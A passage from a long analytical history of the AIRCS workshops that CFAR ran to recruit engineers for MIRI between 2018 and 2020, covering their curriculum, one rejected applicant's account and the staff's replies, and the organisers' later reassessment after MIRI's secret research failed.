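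Salamon recalled that many of CFAR's donors gave because it recruited for MIRI. Workshop fees also mattered, and a good share came from effective altruists, who minded the price less because they saw the workshop as an expense of doing good. When Open Philanthropy made CFAR another grant after the one in 2016, it again cited effective altruism as its main reason. It valued strengthening people's existing ties to the movement as well as introducing people to it.

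The two accounts are mostly compatible. The former staff member was describing what CFAR spent its time on, while Salamon was describing why donors paid for it and whom she was watching. If two of the twenty-five guests at a workshop struck an instructor as possible MIRI researchers, all twenty-five would still take the same classes on habits and planning, so more than nine tenths of the teaching would go to people MIRI would never approach. A donor might still pay for the workshop entirely because of those two, and the instructor might think about them all week.

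The two may still disagree about how much the watching mattered. The former staff member worked on the programs and could see what CFAR taught, but couldn't have known everything Salamon was thinking. Salamon was writing some years later in a fundraising post for a reformed CFAR, which gave her a reason to stress how it differed from the old one. But she knew her own thinking, and she was admitting to something that did her no credit. She also led CFAR for most of these years, so her idea of a promising guest would have influenced whom it invited back.

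If her account is right, the scouting is hard to reconcile with the promise she made in December 2016. Guests who knew that an instructor's interest in them depended on their usefulness to AI safety would probably have felt less flattered, and might have been slower to adopt the instructor's opinions.

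## 2018 to 2020: how AI Risk for Computer Scientists worked

The summer program suited mathematicians, but by the end of 2017 MIRI also wanted programmers. MIRI (2017) told its supporters that it planned to try out some of its ideas in working software and was looking for exceptional software engineers. It hoped to add about ten research staff within two years. Soares explained that MIRI had previously only known how to speed up its research by hiring a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, but now thought it could make good use of excellent engineers from many backgrounds.

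MIRI could also afford the workshops, because donors had been unusually generous in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were high. It spent about $3.75 million in 2018, almost $1 million more than it had planned. Recruiting was the most expensive use of the extra money listed in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

### Work that candidates could not inspect

Soares described the new research in November 2018, but only in outline. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, which improves a system through many small adjustments to its numerical settings. The resulting systems often work well, but people struggle to understand why. MIRI wanted a method that produced systems people could understand and direct from the start. It was also trying to work out which parts of thinking a programmer could build transparently, and running experiments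 on alignment problems it considered deeper than any researchers had yet tested on a computer. Much of the code was in Haskell, a language popular with programmers who enjoy mathematics and abstraction.

The details were to stay inside MIRI. Soares mainly worried that an insight into how to direct a powerful AI might also help somebody build one, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. MIRI's researchers had avoided whole areas of thought because of this worry. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything outside the group. Soares also thought that writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped outsiders little.

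Soares conceded that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Candidates could read MIRI's older papers but couldn't examine the project they would be joining. Even if they had seen it, they might not have been able to tell whether it was making progress, because according to Soares the case for that rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the work academically interesting but of no practical use.

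Technology companies that hire engineers for secret projects don't have to convince them that the work matters if the pay is good enough. MIRI did, because Soares warned that it would be "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job". Candidates had to believe in research that MIRI wouldn't show them, based only on its older work and their opinion of its people. Spending a few days with those people was a sensible way to find out more, since a candidate could learn whether the researchers were clever and sincere, though not whether they were right.

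Soares promised that MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruiting, and he listed the AIRCS workshops among the ways to get to know MIRI. He wrote that many people find MIRI's outlook silly and never change their minds, while others find it silly at first but decide that it makes sense after months or years of its worldview "slowly rubbing off on them". He suggested that anyone who thought this might happen to them should start right away, by reading Yudkowsky, going to AIRCS or an ordinary CFAR workshop, or spending time with people in or near MIRI.

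Here the head of MIRI openly recommended the workshops as a way to acquire its worldview. He added the condition that readers should expect to change their minds because MIRI was onto something, not because "we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". That condition is right, but readers can't apply it in advance, and nearly everyone who changes their mind will believe they met it.

### Who got an invitation

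CFAR had tried something similar in September 2016, when it gave machine learning researchers most of a standard workshop plus a day of discussion about alignment. An FLI grant funded that event, and MIRI wasn't a partner. AIRCS began in February 2018. The former staff member who wrote in 2021 about CFAR's scouting recalled that AIRCS was at first a more or less independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help. It later became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

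Programmers could hear about the workshops from MIRI's blog, CFAR's newsletter or a friend, since MIRI invited people to nominate their friends. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, helped through his contacts in functional programming, the style Haskell was designed for. Other people came to AIRCS because they had applied for a job at MIRI. *AIRCS Workshop How I failed to be recruited at MIRI* describes how Arthur, a logic researcher, applied after Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post urging software engineers in effective altruism to do so.

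Buck Shlegeris wrote that post. MIRI had announced his arrival in September 2018, together with its new workshops for engineers. In an online Q&A in November 2019, he said he spent about half his time on technical research and half on recruitment and outreach. He handled the intake of AIRCS participants, taught classes and led discussions at the workshops, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs. He also managed a program that paid people to study machine learning for three months so they could move into AI safety. He had once led a group of effective altruists along the East Coast to meet readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex*.

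Admission depended mainly on technical ability. Soares wrote that the workshops were open only to people whom Shlegeris considered "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", and called this judgement arbitrary. A former AIRCS staff member believed that all or most participants had a technical interview before being invited, but left it to Shlegeris to confirm this. Arthur took an online quiz and had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, the second of which was technical. MIRI then invited him to a workshop and paid him to do a two-day programming task.

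The filter had some exceptions. CFAR (2019) said that AIRCS also took mathematicians, physicists and others with significant technical skill, and Arthur knew of an economist, the president of Effective Altruism France, who had been invited.

Participants didn't have to be worried about AI. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) said the workshops were for bright computer scientists "with or without previous interest in AI safety". At Arthur's workshop, one participant was doing a doctorate related to AI safety, while others knew nothing about the subject and had come out of curiosity or to learn why effective altruists talked about it so much. The organisers of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), by contrast, wanted people who were already serious about alignment, so the staff had more scope to change minds at AIRCS.

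### The days at Bodega Bay

The organisers' figures for how often AIRCS ran differ a little. CFAR and MIRI's advertisement for it alongside the 2019 summer program said that a workshop took place about every two months. An organiser later said there were about nine a year. MIRI counted eight in 2018. It gave the same number for 2019 and expected to run ten in 2020 (MIRI, 2019). The organiser said that each workshop had about fifteen participants, fewer than the 23 at the 2016 event, to allow more one-to-one conversation.

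MIRI flew participants to the San Francisco area from anywhere in the world. They met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and travelled two hours together to CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Most shared rooms. They spent the days on talks, classes, discussions and walks, and the evenings on games, a night hike or more discussion.

MIRI paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent CFAR some researchers to help run them, and CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on them. MIRI's 2018 review lists about $170,000 spent on research interns and $54,000 on retraining grants. It attributes most of the remaining unplanned spending on recruitment and similar programs to AIRCS, but gives no separate total for the workshops.

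About half the curriculum was on alignment and half on rationality. The staff taught most classes to small groups, repeating each class until everyone had attended it. The alignment half covered forecasting, what different researchers thought the technical problems were, and possible lines of research.

Shlegeris gave one of the talks on forecasting. As Arthur remembered it, he multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire and by the number of living creatures, and compared the result with the processing power of computers. The comparison suggested that existing supercomputers should be able to simulate a human brain, and future ones the whole evolution of life. He then asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Arthur said Shlegeris often did this.

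The teachers kept asking for objections, which counts against the idea that the workshops were mere indoctrination. But the best objection to a forecast may depend on facts about neuroscience or computing that nobody in a group of programmers knows. Participants who couldn't find a flaw in an hour learned something about the argument's strength, but less than they might have learned from a week of reading its critics.

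The staff also taught approaches that competed with MIRI's. One was iterated distillation and amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. A person solves hard problems with the help of several AI assistants, and a new AI learns to imitate what they do together. Copies of the new AI then become the assistants, and the process repeats. MIRI had published a list of challenges to the proposal in 2018, but in 2019 it hired Evan Hubinger, who planned to keep working on a problem within Christiano's approach. Christiano also visited that summer's MSFP to explain his research.

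MIRI said it didn't expect everyone doing its more mathematical research to share the same view of the problem. Shlegeris thought that anyone entering AI safety had to accept that at least half the experts would consider their research misguided. Recruits evidently didn't have to agree with all of MIRI's views on methods. But the disagreements that CFAR and MIRI described were mostly between people who already agreed that advanced AI was dangerous. Most of the staff came from MIRI or CFAR, so newcomers probably heard several opinions about how to align a powerful AI and much less from anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated.

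### Common sense and circling

The rationality classes included some of CFAR's usual techniques, such as double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Over time the organisers added more material on the biases and confusions that come up when people discuss AI risk.

Salamon described some of these confusions in December 2019. She thought that taking seriously the possibility of AI far beyond human abilities often disrupted people's thinking more than losing a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they were still allowed to spend money on themselves. Others might go to the beach with friends to avoid burning out and find that the friends seemed to be making "meaningless mouth-noises" about nothing important. She considered all of this mistaken and wanted people to keep their common sense. She half-seriously suggested renaming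 CFAR the Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios.

In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), an online question-and-answer session, Adam Scholl described another confusion he often met at AIRCS but rarely at other workshops. Participants would ask whether calling something good means anything, or why having a goal is a reason to pursue it. Scholl would point to a nearby tree. One can truthfully call it a member of a species, a thing people call a tree, or an arrangement of particles, as long as one keeps track of which description is in use. He thought people could talk sensibly about goals in the same way if they specified whether "good" meant good by society's standards, by their present preferences, or by the preferences they would have after more thought.

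These classes probably helped people who were already frightened or confused. But participants who weren't sure whether AI was dangerous might have taken the classes, and the staff's concern for their wellbeing, as evidence that it was. On the other hand, people who feel free to keep their jobs, friends and ordinary moral rules are under less pressure to decide quickly.

Much of the remaining time went to circling, a guided group conversation in which people talk about what they feel towards one another in the moment. The former staff member who worked at AIRCS estimated that circling made up about a quarter of the workshops' content. Arthur took part in two small circles on the first two days and a long one with the whole workshop on the third. If that estimate is right, circling took up about half the time that the organisers gave to rationality.

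Scholl said CFAR took up circling because many of the promising people around the organisation seemed bad at imagining how a conversation felt to the person they were talking to. This worried the staff partly because researchers often can't put their early hunches about a problem into words, and a colleague who notices only words will miss them. CFAR borrowed the practice from people who specialised in this kind of awareness. Scholl admitted that for a while CFAR employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that struck him as epistemically unhealthy.

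One reader who had enjoyed circling worried that CFAR explored such practices without later writing up what it had learned, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of it was true. MIRI's candidates couldn't check its private research either, so at AIRCS they had to take both CFAR's lessons and MIRI's research on trust.

### Assessing the guests

In a 2025 discussion of CFAR's past conduct, the former staff member described the AIRCS workshops as part of an extended interview process. Staff and participants assessed each other, and staff also, "to some extent", enculturated participants into the culture of MIRI and the rationalist community. The setting was "dramatically less formal and more vulnerable than most job interviews". Staff might spend several days having deep personal conversations with someone and trying to help with their problems, then decide fairly quickly at a staff meeting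 that this person hadn't made the cut. The former staff member said this could feel callous.

The former staff member also defended the workshops. The staff knew about this tension, discussed it at the time and, in the former staff member's opinion, handled it well overall. Most participants had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and those who didn't mainly felt they had wasted their time. The former staff member knew of nobody the staff had exploited or treated badly, but was speaking only from personal experience and asked to hear of any such cases.

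This testimony is valuable because someone defending AIRCS still listed enculturation among its purposes. The culture went beyond beliefs about AI, and much of it consisted of habits such as asking what would change one's mind. But because a job might be at stake, the staff couldn't easily tell whether a guest who had started to talk like them had been persuaded or was being agreeable.

Salamon said that many AIRCS and MSFP participants came to several workshops, returning to their ordinary jobs or studies for some months in between while the ideas sank in. She called this a "slow acculturation process". In the summer of 2019, CFAR and MIRI also ran a workshop for AIRCS alumni who wanted to go deeper. Repeated visits were fairer than a single intense one because people had a few months at home to find objections and hear from friends who thought the whole thing absurd. But people who found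 good objections were probably less likely to come back.

Kmett went to more workshops than most, eight to ten by his estimate in a comment under Arthur's account. He said he went partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with the kind of computer scientists and mathematicians he knew. He had a reputation among functional programmers and didn't want to give them the wrong impression of MIRI through lack of preparation. A member of MIRI's staff was therefore also using the workshops to get better at making its case.

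### A hiring ground for MIRI and others

People involved with AIRCS described its purpose differently. The former staff member called the workshops "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and remembered the website describing them that way. MIRI's AIRCS page, as updated in 2023, calls them a gathering place for discussion and doesn't mention jobs. But MIRI was open about recruiting in Soares's 2018 announcement, which listed the workshops under what to do "if you think you might want to work here" and added that their scope was wider than hiring. Anyone who read the announcement would have known that MIRI was looking for staff, though a programmer who came at a friend's suggestion might not have read it.

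Salamon replied to Arthur that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that". She hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. In its review of 2018, MIRI likewise said it wanted to help participants decide whether and how to contribute, and to find out whether they might like to join MIRI or another alignment group. CFAR told donors more directly in December 2019 that the workshops were "designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs".

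In 2021 Salamon accepted the commenter's guess that CFAR had been about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI, but neither of them explained what it was 60 percent of. In December 2019 she had put AIRCS and MSFP together at about half of CFAR's staff workshop-days over the past year. Another 30 percent or so had gone into mainline workshops, reunions and other alumni events that had nothing to do with AI. The 60 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of CFAR's time, because some participants in AIRCS and MSFP went to work for other organisations or never changed jobs. It is more believable as a rough guess at how much of CFAR's purpose in those years was to supply MIRI, since CFAR itself said that AIRCS was mainly for MIRI's benefit.

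CFAR reported that AIRCS graduates had also taken positions outside MIRI, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the research company Ought, and OpenAI's alignment team. MIRI made two retraining grants in 2018, and one of the recipients also went elsewhere, becoming a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

By December 2019, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, according to CFAR, and more were in its hiring process. Only one participant in the 2018 workshops had joined full-time by MIRI's May 2019 review. Four more had taken internships, and MIRI thought about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. By the end of 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due to start in February, and it said the people it hired or gave job trials typically came from AIRCS. CFAR's count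 doesn't cover anyone hired from the last workshops, which took place in early 2020 before the pandemic.

By December 2019, twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research across all organisations. If MIRI's six hires were all among them, at most six people had gone elsewhere. CFAR judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the twelve cases. Its August 2019 newsletter used a stricter test. It reported that eight graduates had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. The others might well have moved into the field anyway.

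Sixteen workshops of about fifteen people would have had some 240 places, so MIRI had hired about one person for every forty places. The rate per person was a little higher because some people attended more than once, and many participants never wanted a job at MIRI. The staff could still be selective, because they had scores of technically able people to choose from and had spent several days getting to know each of them and learning what they thought of MIRI's ideas.

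## A rejected applicant's account and the replies to it

MIRI got to know Arthur at a workshop and then turned him down. He published his account around the beginning of 2020, and Shlegeris, his recruiter, replied almost at once. Salamon and Kmett also joined the discussion, so readers can compare the candidate's view of what was happening with the staff's.

### From a Facebook post to California

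Arthur discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's fan fiction and essays. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the mathematics of simple abstract machines), and he thought of himself as only on the fringes of effective altruism. In *AIRCS Workshop* he wrote that he had never quite understood what MIRI did, but that it seemed to involve a lot of enjoyable mathematics. Shlegeris's February 2019 appeal addressed software engineers in effective altruism. Arthur didn't fit that description, but he applied anyway and left it to MIRI to decide whether he was suitable.

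On the first call he told the interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. At best, he was convinced that its staff believed it was. MIRI depended on donations from people it had persuaded, so it had a reason to be persuasive whether or not it was right. The best argument he could find in its favor was that its founders had worried about AI before they could expect anyone to pay them for it. He assumed this had ended his application, but the interviewer didn't seem to mind.

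The second call was technical, and Arthur got some of the answers wrong. MIRI then told him it wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding, and gave him fourteen hours of programming to do over two days. Two hours' pay at MIRI's rate was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. Arthur wondered why MIRI had invited him to California before finding out whether he could do the task. Shlegeris later explained that he had thought Arthur would very probably do well, and that Arthur did.

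Arthur also read what MIRI's critics had written. He could see why an organisation that asks for money to save the world might sound like a cult, but he found it hard to be frightened of MIRI because it was giving him money. He reasoned that even a one percent chance of the work being important would make it better than most jobs he could find, so he was willing to work for MIRI without believing in it.

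### Honesty in front of a recruiter

Arthur went to the workshop to learn what people could do about AI safety, to understand why they thought the danger so likely, to get an internship, and to see California and its rationalists. By his own account, he mostly achieved the last goal, partly achieved the second, and completely failed at the other two.

His main difficulty was that he was supposed to be open at the workshop while MIRI was considering him for a job. As he understood circling, he had to be as honest as possible about his feelings, among people who might have a say in whether to hire him. The same difficulty arose in the rationality classes, where participants practised each technique on a problem of their own. One of Arthur's biggest problems was that he had no salary, and the instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on his application. On the last day, he had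 to fill in a feedback form about the event, which for him was partly a job interview, without knowing the result.

Arthur didn't think anyone was taking notes on him. Someone from MIRI told him to treat the workshop as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts, and he believed the staff saw it that way. He pointed out that it could be a job interview even if the staff didn't think of it as one.

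The prospect of a job made Arthur less open. When Shlegeris asked what was wrong with his forecast about computing power, Arthur said that a simulation would have to include the environment as well as brains. He actually thought the whole argument made no sense, because fast enough computers don't by themselves produce new technology. He kept this to himself, partly because he couldn't see how to explain it briefly, and he noted that saying so probably wouldn't have helped him get hired. He also never asked why MIRI wanted developers, although he had hoped to find out.

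During a trip to the beach, Arthur finally told his recruiter how hard it was to attend a CFAR workshop and a job interview at the same time. The recruiter could see that circles might be a problem but said nothing could be done about it. Arthur suggested warning future candidates. He added that having an answer about the job would solve his problem, then quickly said he wasn't asking for one. He later admitted that this was dishonest. He was fairly sure he wouldn't get the job and would have liked to know, but he thought asking would hurt his chances.

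Arthur was unusually blunt for a job applicant. If he withheld his main objection to a talk whose speaker had asked for objections, more cautious candidates probably withheld more. The staff and other participants would then have heard less disagreement than there was, and the participants might reasonably have concluded that there were no good objections.

Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI had decided not to move forward with him "right now".

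### What the staff disputed

In his reply, Shlegeris called Arthur a really smart person and a good programmer. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be as frank as possible with applicants and thought he was unusually frank. He also believed he did warn candidates about the awkwardness, and Arthur conceded that he might have forgotten the warning. Shlegeris said that "being asked to be as honest as possible" was a pretty bad description of circling. He may well have been right, but a candidate who thinks he has to be honest in an exercise faces the same problem even if he has misunderstood the exercise.

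Salamon thanked Arthur for describing what had distressed him. She thought job applications were perhaps always a bit awkward, and said the organisers kept making small adjustments in response to feedback like his.

Shlegeris and Salamon both objected to a passage about how to discuss AI safety. Arthur had written that Salamon "gave us a rule" not to go into it with people who hadn't said they wanted to hear about it. By his account, they could mention the subject or share a book, but with a warning to read it only if the person felt ready. Shlegeris called this a substantial misunderstanding. He thought Salamon had been describing her view of how people should relate to AI risk, not proposing a rule. Salamon said that neither she nor AIRCS asked people to follow such a rule, though she usually followed one herself and often told people about her caution when they asked whether to spread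 the word. Arthur answered that he had taken it as a common courtesy, like not showing pictures of slaughterhouses to people who haven't chosen to look.

These versions are fairly close. Salamon had the habit and told people about it. Arthur mistook it for an instruction, which is easy to do when the person describing her habits is also running the workshop. Participants could pick up much of the staff's culture this way without anyone meaning to teach it.

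The caution also affected what Arthur heard about AI. He asked a MIRI researcher why there was no lecture on why advanced AI might arrive soon. The researcher disliked the idea of telling a whole group "why we're all going to die in the next few decades". The omission suggests that the staff cared about more than making converts. But Arthur had come partly to hear the argument, and he found the staff more willing to help people cope with the conclusion than to defend it.

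Arthur's memory of what others said was not always good. He had written that Davidad, a speaker who once tried to simulate a worm's nervous system, was now glad that nobody had succeeded. Davidad replied that he had never believed this and wished more neuroscientists were working on the problem. Arthur said he was becoming frightened by how many things he had got wrong. His account is more reliable about what he felt and did. He tried to write as much as he could before MIRI gave him its decision, which should have limited the effect of disappointment.

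It is harder to tell how typical Arthur's experience was. He wrote for future applicants, but remarked that everyone who had commented so far worked for LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR. One of them, Ben, thought that mixing social life with hiring was common in the Bay Area but had bothered Arthur more than most people. Ben was guessing, and candidates who feared that complaining would lose them a job had good reason to keep quiet. A later reader named Mark, who had attended the 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers, said he had left similarly confused and told Arthur that it wasn't his fault.

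In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), another applicant complains that MIRI never got back in touch about an engineering job they applied for in February 2020, though it had promised to do so once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring. The two accounts suggest that MIRI could be clumsy with applicants, but they don't show how it usually chose among them.

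### Why MIRI turned him down

Explaining the rejection, Shlegeris said his best guess before the workshop had been that Arthur didn't have enough background in AI safety to be a good fit immediately. Inviting him was a gamble, and the workshop persuaded Shlegeris that it had failed. Arthur had therefore passed the technical test but was rejected for something else, possibly what he knew, what he believed or how much he cared.

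Shlegeris gave Arthur's lack of knowledge as the reason, which makes sense for the job. He explained in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019) that MIRI's engineers had to make many of their own decisions about what to work on, so they needed to understand how their work fitted into everything else. Arthur had only skimmed MIRI's writing. But his recruiter had known this since the first interviews, and Arthur could not have acquired a background in the field in four days. He therefore found the rejection unsurprising and couldn't understand why MIRI had considered him at all.

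Arthur suspected that his disagreement had also counted against him. He accepted that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous, and even that a hundred researchers should spend their careers on the problem if there was a two percent chance of every life being destroyed in the next century. But he kept asking the staff why they thought the chance was that high. One told him that general AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Others pointed to how fast the field was moving, or said that if AI research got stuck, people could still create general AI by simulating a brain.

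Arthur thought that either route might need fundamental discoveries. He doubted that companies would pay for decades of research with no return, or that universities could, given their shrinking budgets and the pressure on professors to publish. He had the last of these conversations just after the class on double crux. Neither side changed its mind, but he came away understanding that he was far more pessimistic than most of the staff about the future of research, which is a good result for double crux.

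But a MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. If understanding a risk means agreeing that it is large, no sceptic can pass a test of understanding, however well informed. Mark, the reader who had been to the 2016 workshop, thought Arthur had understood the arguments rather well.

MIRI clearly didn't require the people it invited to agree with it. Arthur said on the first call that he doubted the importance of its work, and MIRI could have rejected him then, after spending only an hour on him. Instead it paid him for two days of work and flew him to California. It may still have wanted agreement from the people it hired. Taking a chance on someone with little background makes the most sense if the workshop might change him, and four days are more likely to change a person's opinions or enthusiasm than to make him an expert. If MIRI invited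 doubters and hired those who came to agree with it, the workshops instilled its view and selected the people who adopted it. Shlegeris never described the process that way, so this is only a possible explanation for why MIRI took the chance.

A lack of interest fits the facts at least as well. Shlegeris described Arthur as "not that involved with the AI safety community", which is about how he spent his time as much as what he knew. Arthur admitted that he might never get round to working on alignment by himself, because many other subjects interested him and he needed to learn whatever would get him a job. In his online Q&A, Shlegeris said that effective altruism organisations found it easier to trust members of the movement with work that was hard to supervise, partly because members might care more about the work itself. MIRI's secret and loosely managed research was work of this kind.

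I find interest, along with the knowledge that interested people pick up, the most likely explanation, but it can't be separated entirely from belief.

Few people spend years reading about a danger they consider remote. Shlegeris said he probably wouldn't be working on AI safety if he thought the chance of general AI within fifty years was below 30 percent. Someone who doubted that general AI would ever arrive would have even less reason to get involved.

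Some candidates ruled themselves out before MIRI could reject them. Shlegeris described four talented people who had recently turned down technical work on existential risks. One had a comfortable job and another was in the middle of a doctorate. The third thought general AI was probably a long way off, and the fourth wasn't sure it was reasonable to believe all the unusual things effective altruists believe. When people with doubts like the last two turned down such work, MIRI's staff would have become more unanimous even if its recruiters had never asked candidates for their opinions.

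### Edward Kmett at the edge of MIRI's program

Ben told Arthur that he chose collaborators for how they thought, and rarely considered whether they used phrases like "AI safety". He gave Kmett as an example, believing that Kmett mostly did his own work and joined MIRI's researchers where their interests overlapped. Arthur remembered Kmett describing it differently but wouldn't repeat a private conversation. Kmett then posted his first comment on the site to say that Ben's description was close to the truth.

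MIRI had hired him on roughly these terms. In its announcement, MIRI (2018) said he would divide his time between helping the research team grow and developing a programming language and tools for writing complex programs with known desirable properties. It didn't consider this part of its core research. It hoped that he and his colleagues would learn from one another and "converge on research directions over time". Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor to MIRI, initially funded the position.

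About sixteen months into working with MIRI, Kmett wrote that he had been "internalizing MIRI's goals" and looking for obstacles in nearby research that he could remove. He referred to MIRI's work as "their (our? our) work". He described the direction in which he wanted to push the world and the direction in which MIRI wanted to push it as two vectors, whose dot product measures how far a push along one is also a push along the other. He thought he could maximize this overlap by working around the edges. Some of his projects also needed feedback from outsiders, which he couldn't get by working in private, though he sometimes helped with MIRI's private projects when he had relevant experience.

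Kmett's comment is evidence that someone could warm to MIRI's outlook after joining. The workshops where he practised explaining AI safety may have contributed, since people can convince themselves of a view by repeatedly arguing for it. But Kmett credited Soares, who had let him choose what to work on, and joked that Soares couldn't have found a more effective way "to leash me to his cause". Being free to disagree with MIRI seems to have made him keener to help it. He was writing publicly about his employer, under a post criticising its hiring, so he would probably have kept any serious misgivings to himself.

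He described being free to choose what to work on, and said nothing to suggest that he doubted the danger of AI. His case therefore shows that MIRI could accommodate someone outside its own research approach, but not whether it would have been as comfortable with a colleague who thought the danger was exaggerated. MIRI also had a good reason to be flexible with him, because he was famous among the programmers it wanted to recruit.

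Arthur had no such standing. Kmett told him that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the workshop, and that he was sorry the recruitment hadn't worked out. Arthur would have loved to work with him, but understood that Kmett already had an assistant. Kmett eventually left MIRI. Serokell's functional programming podcast, *Functional Futures*, later introduced him as head of software engineering at Groq, which makes AI chips.

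## 2020 to 2022: the programs end and their organiser reassesses them

The pandemic stopped the AIRCS workshops early in 2020, because they involved flying fifteen strangers to Bodega Bay to share bedrooms. In March MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. By the time vaccines arrived, MIRI no longer needed the people it would have met at the workshops.

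### MIRI gives up the research it was hiring for

MIRI had wanted engineers for the private research that Soares outlined in 2018. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought it was moving too slowly to succeed before general AI arrived. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

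Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the project or start new experiments. MIRI's older mathematical research on agents continued.

The engineers had joined largely because they trusted Soares and Yudkowsky. The project's failure doesn't prove that they were wrong to do so, since good researchers often fail. But to the extent that the engineers' confidence came from these two men, it was never independent evidence that the project would succeed.

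After the failure, MIRI changed its view of its own methods but little else. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said whatever they tried next would probably not resemble the work popular elsewhere. A critic could conclude that no result would make MIRI think better of its rivals. But MIRI told donors who had given it more than $6 million that year that its favourite project had failed, and an organisation that cared mainly about morale would have been vaguer.

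The quarantine groups are also a partial counterexample to the idea that people who live together harden one another's beliefs. MIRI reported that its researchers had become quicker to try decisive experiments and change direction, and gave the move away from the 2017 project as the biggest example. But the leaders had also lost hope in that project, so nobody had to disagree with them to drop it. MIRI liked the arrangement so much that it considered leaving Berkeley permanently and making its workplace more like a small research retreat.

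In October 2021 Salamon said that the end of some MIRI research programs, more than the pandemic, was why there had been no AIRCS workshops since COVID vaccines became available. MIRI had sponsored the workshops because it needed staff for those programs. She was still interested in running something similar, but less tied to MIRI, for any group that would help pay for it or lend researchers.

MIRI stopped paying for the workshops when it stopped hiring for the project, which is some evidence that it had mainly wanted them for recruiting. If it had mainly wanted to spread concern about AI, it would have had as much reason to pay for them in 2021 as in 2019. But it was reconsidering its whole strategy at the time and might have stopped sponsoring workshops anyway.

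CFAR was changing too. Salamon said more of its staff now worked by the hour, and people with their own projects could use its venue and money. She also wanted nobody at CFAR to speak for the others or organise them into "a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". Over the next year she tried to work out what had been wrong with the old arrangement.

### Keeping the classes that worked

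Salamon's *Comment reply* (June 2022) answered a reader on LessWrong. She had said that CFAR ran into the same problem as nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s, and the reader asked what the problem was. CFAR had wanted to develop an art of rationality that would help people make progress on hard questions such as AI risk, but she thought it hadn't got as far as one might have hoped. Its staff kept or dropped a class based on how useful it seemed to them, how much students liked it, and whether it changed students in ways the staff approved of. They didn't check often enough whether it helped anyone do difficult work outside CFAR.

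Salamon had hoped that fear of AI would keep the staff honest about which methods worked, because they would need working methods to survive. But it would take years to learn whether a technique helped with AI safety. The staff could learn much sooner whether it moved participants towards careers in AI safety, made participants admire the staff, or left them likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon thinks that she and some others responded to these quicker signals, and that this made their work worse.

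In programs that supported MIRI's research, however, the staff could sometimes see whether a technique helped researchers think. One such technique was Focusing, the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's method for finding words for a vague feeling that something is off. It gained respect at CFAR partly because it had contributed to concrete research.

Salamon had meant to avoid persuading people, and her 2016 promise to teach thinking skills and not opinions seems to have been sincere. But she also believed that people failed to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their reasoning, so the right way to bring them to AI safety was to improve their reasoning in general. This belief made the promise very hard to check, because if doubt is a symptom of poor thinking, a class that turns doubters into believers seems to have improved their thinking. An organiser who kept the classes that seemed to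 work would have a persuasive curriculum after a few years, even if nobody had designed one.

Salamon described her motive more harshly than most of her critics had. She wrote that the feedback that shaped her teaching often came down to whether a technique served "my desire for a certain ideology to be in control of people".

In the comments on the post, she said that AI had influenced CFAR's general workshops as well. The 2012 camps included a class or two on AI safety, which CFAR then dropped from the official program. She still wanted to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI. The same concern affected whom she admitted. One reader doubted that anyone needed the theorem for this. A short story about postage stamps had convinced that reader about fifteen years earlier, without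 any knowledge of Bayes, and the reader thought it might be better to look for people who react this way than to try to produce them.

Another reader considered AI safety a very poor subject for learning rationality, because the instructors had already made up their minds and would naturally help students reach the same belief. Salamon wanted to keep the two subjects together, since thinking about how to build an intelligent machine had sometimes improved CFAR's ideas about human reasoning. But she admitted that for most of its history CFAR had treated rationality as a skill that individuals needed more of, and had neglected the skill of resisting group pressure. Some of her colleagues had argued for teaching this, but it wasn't clear to her how to do it.

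### Internal double crux on AI risk

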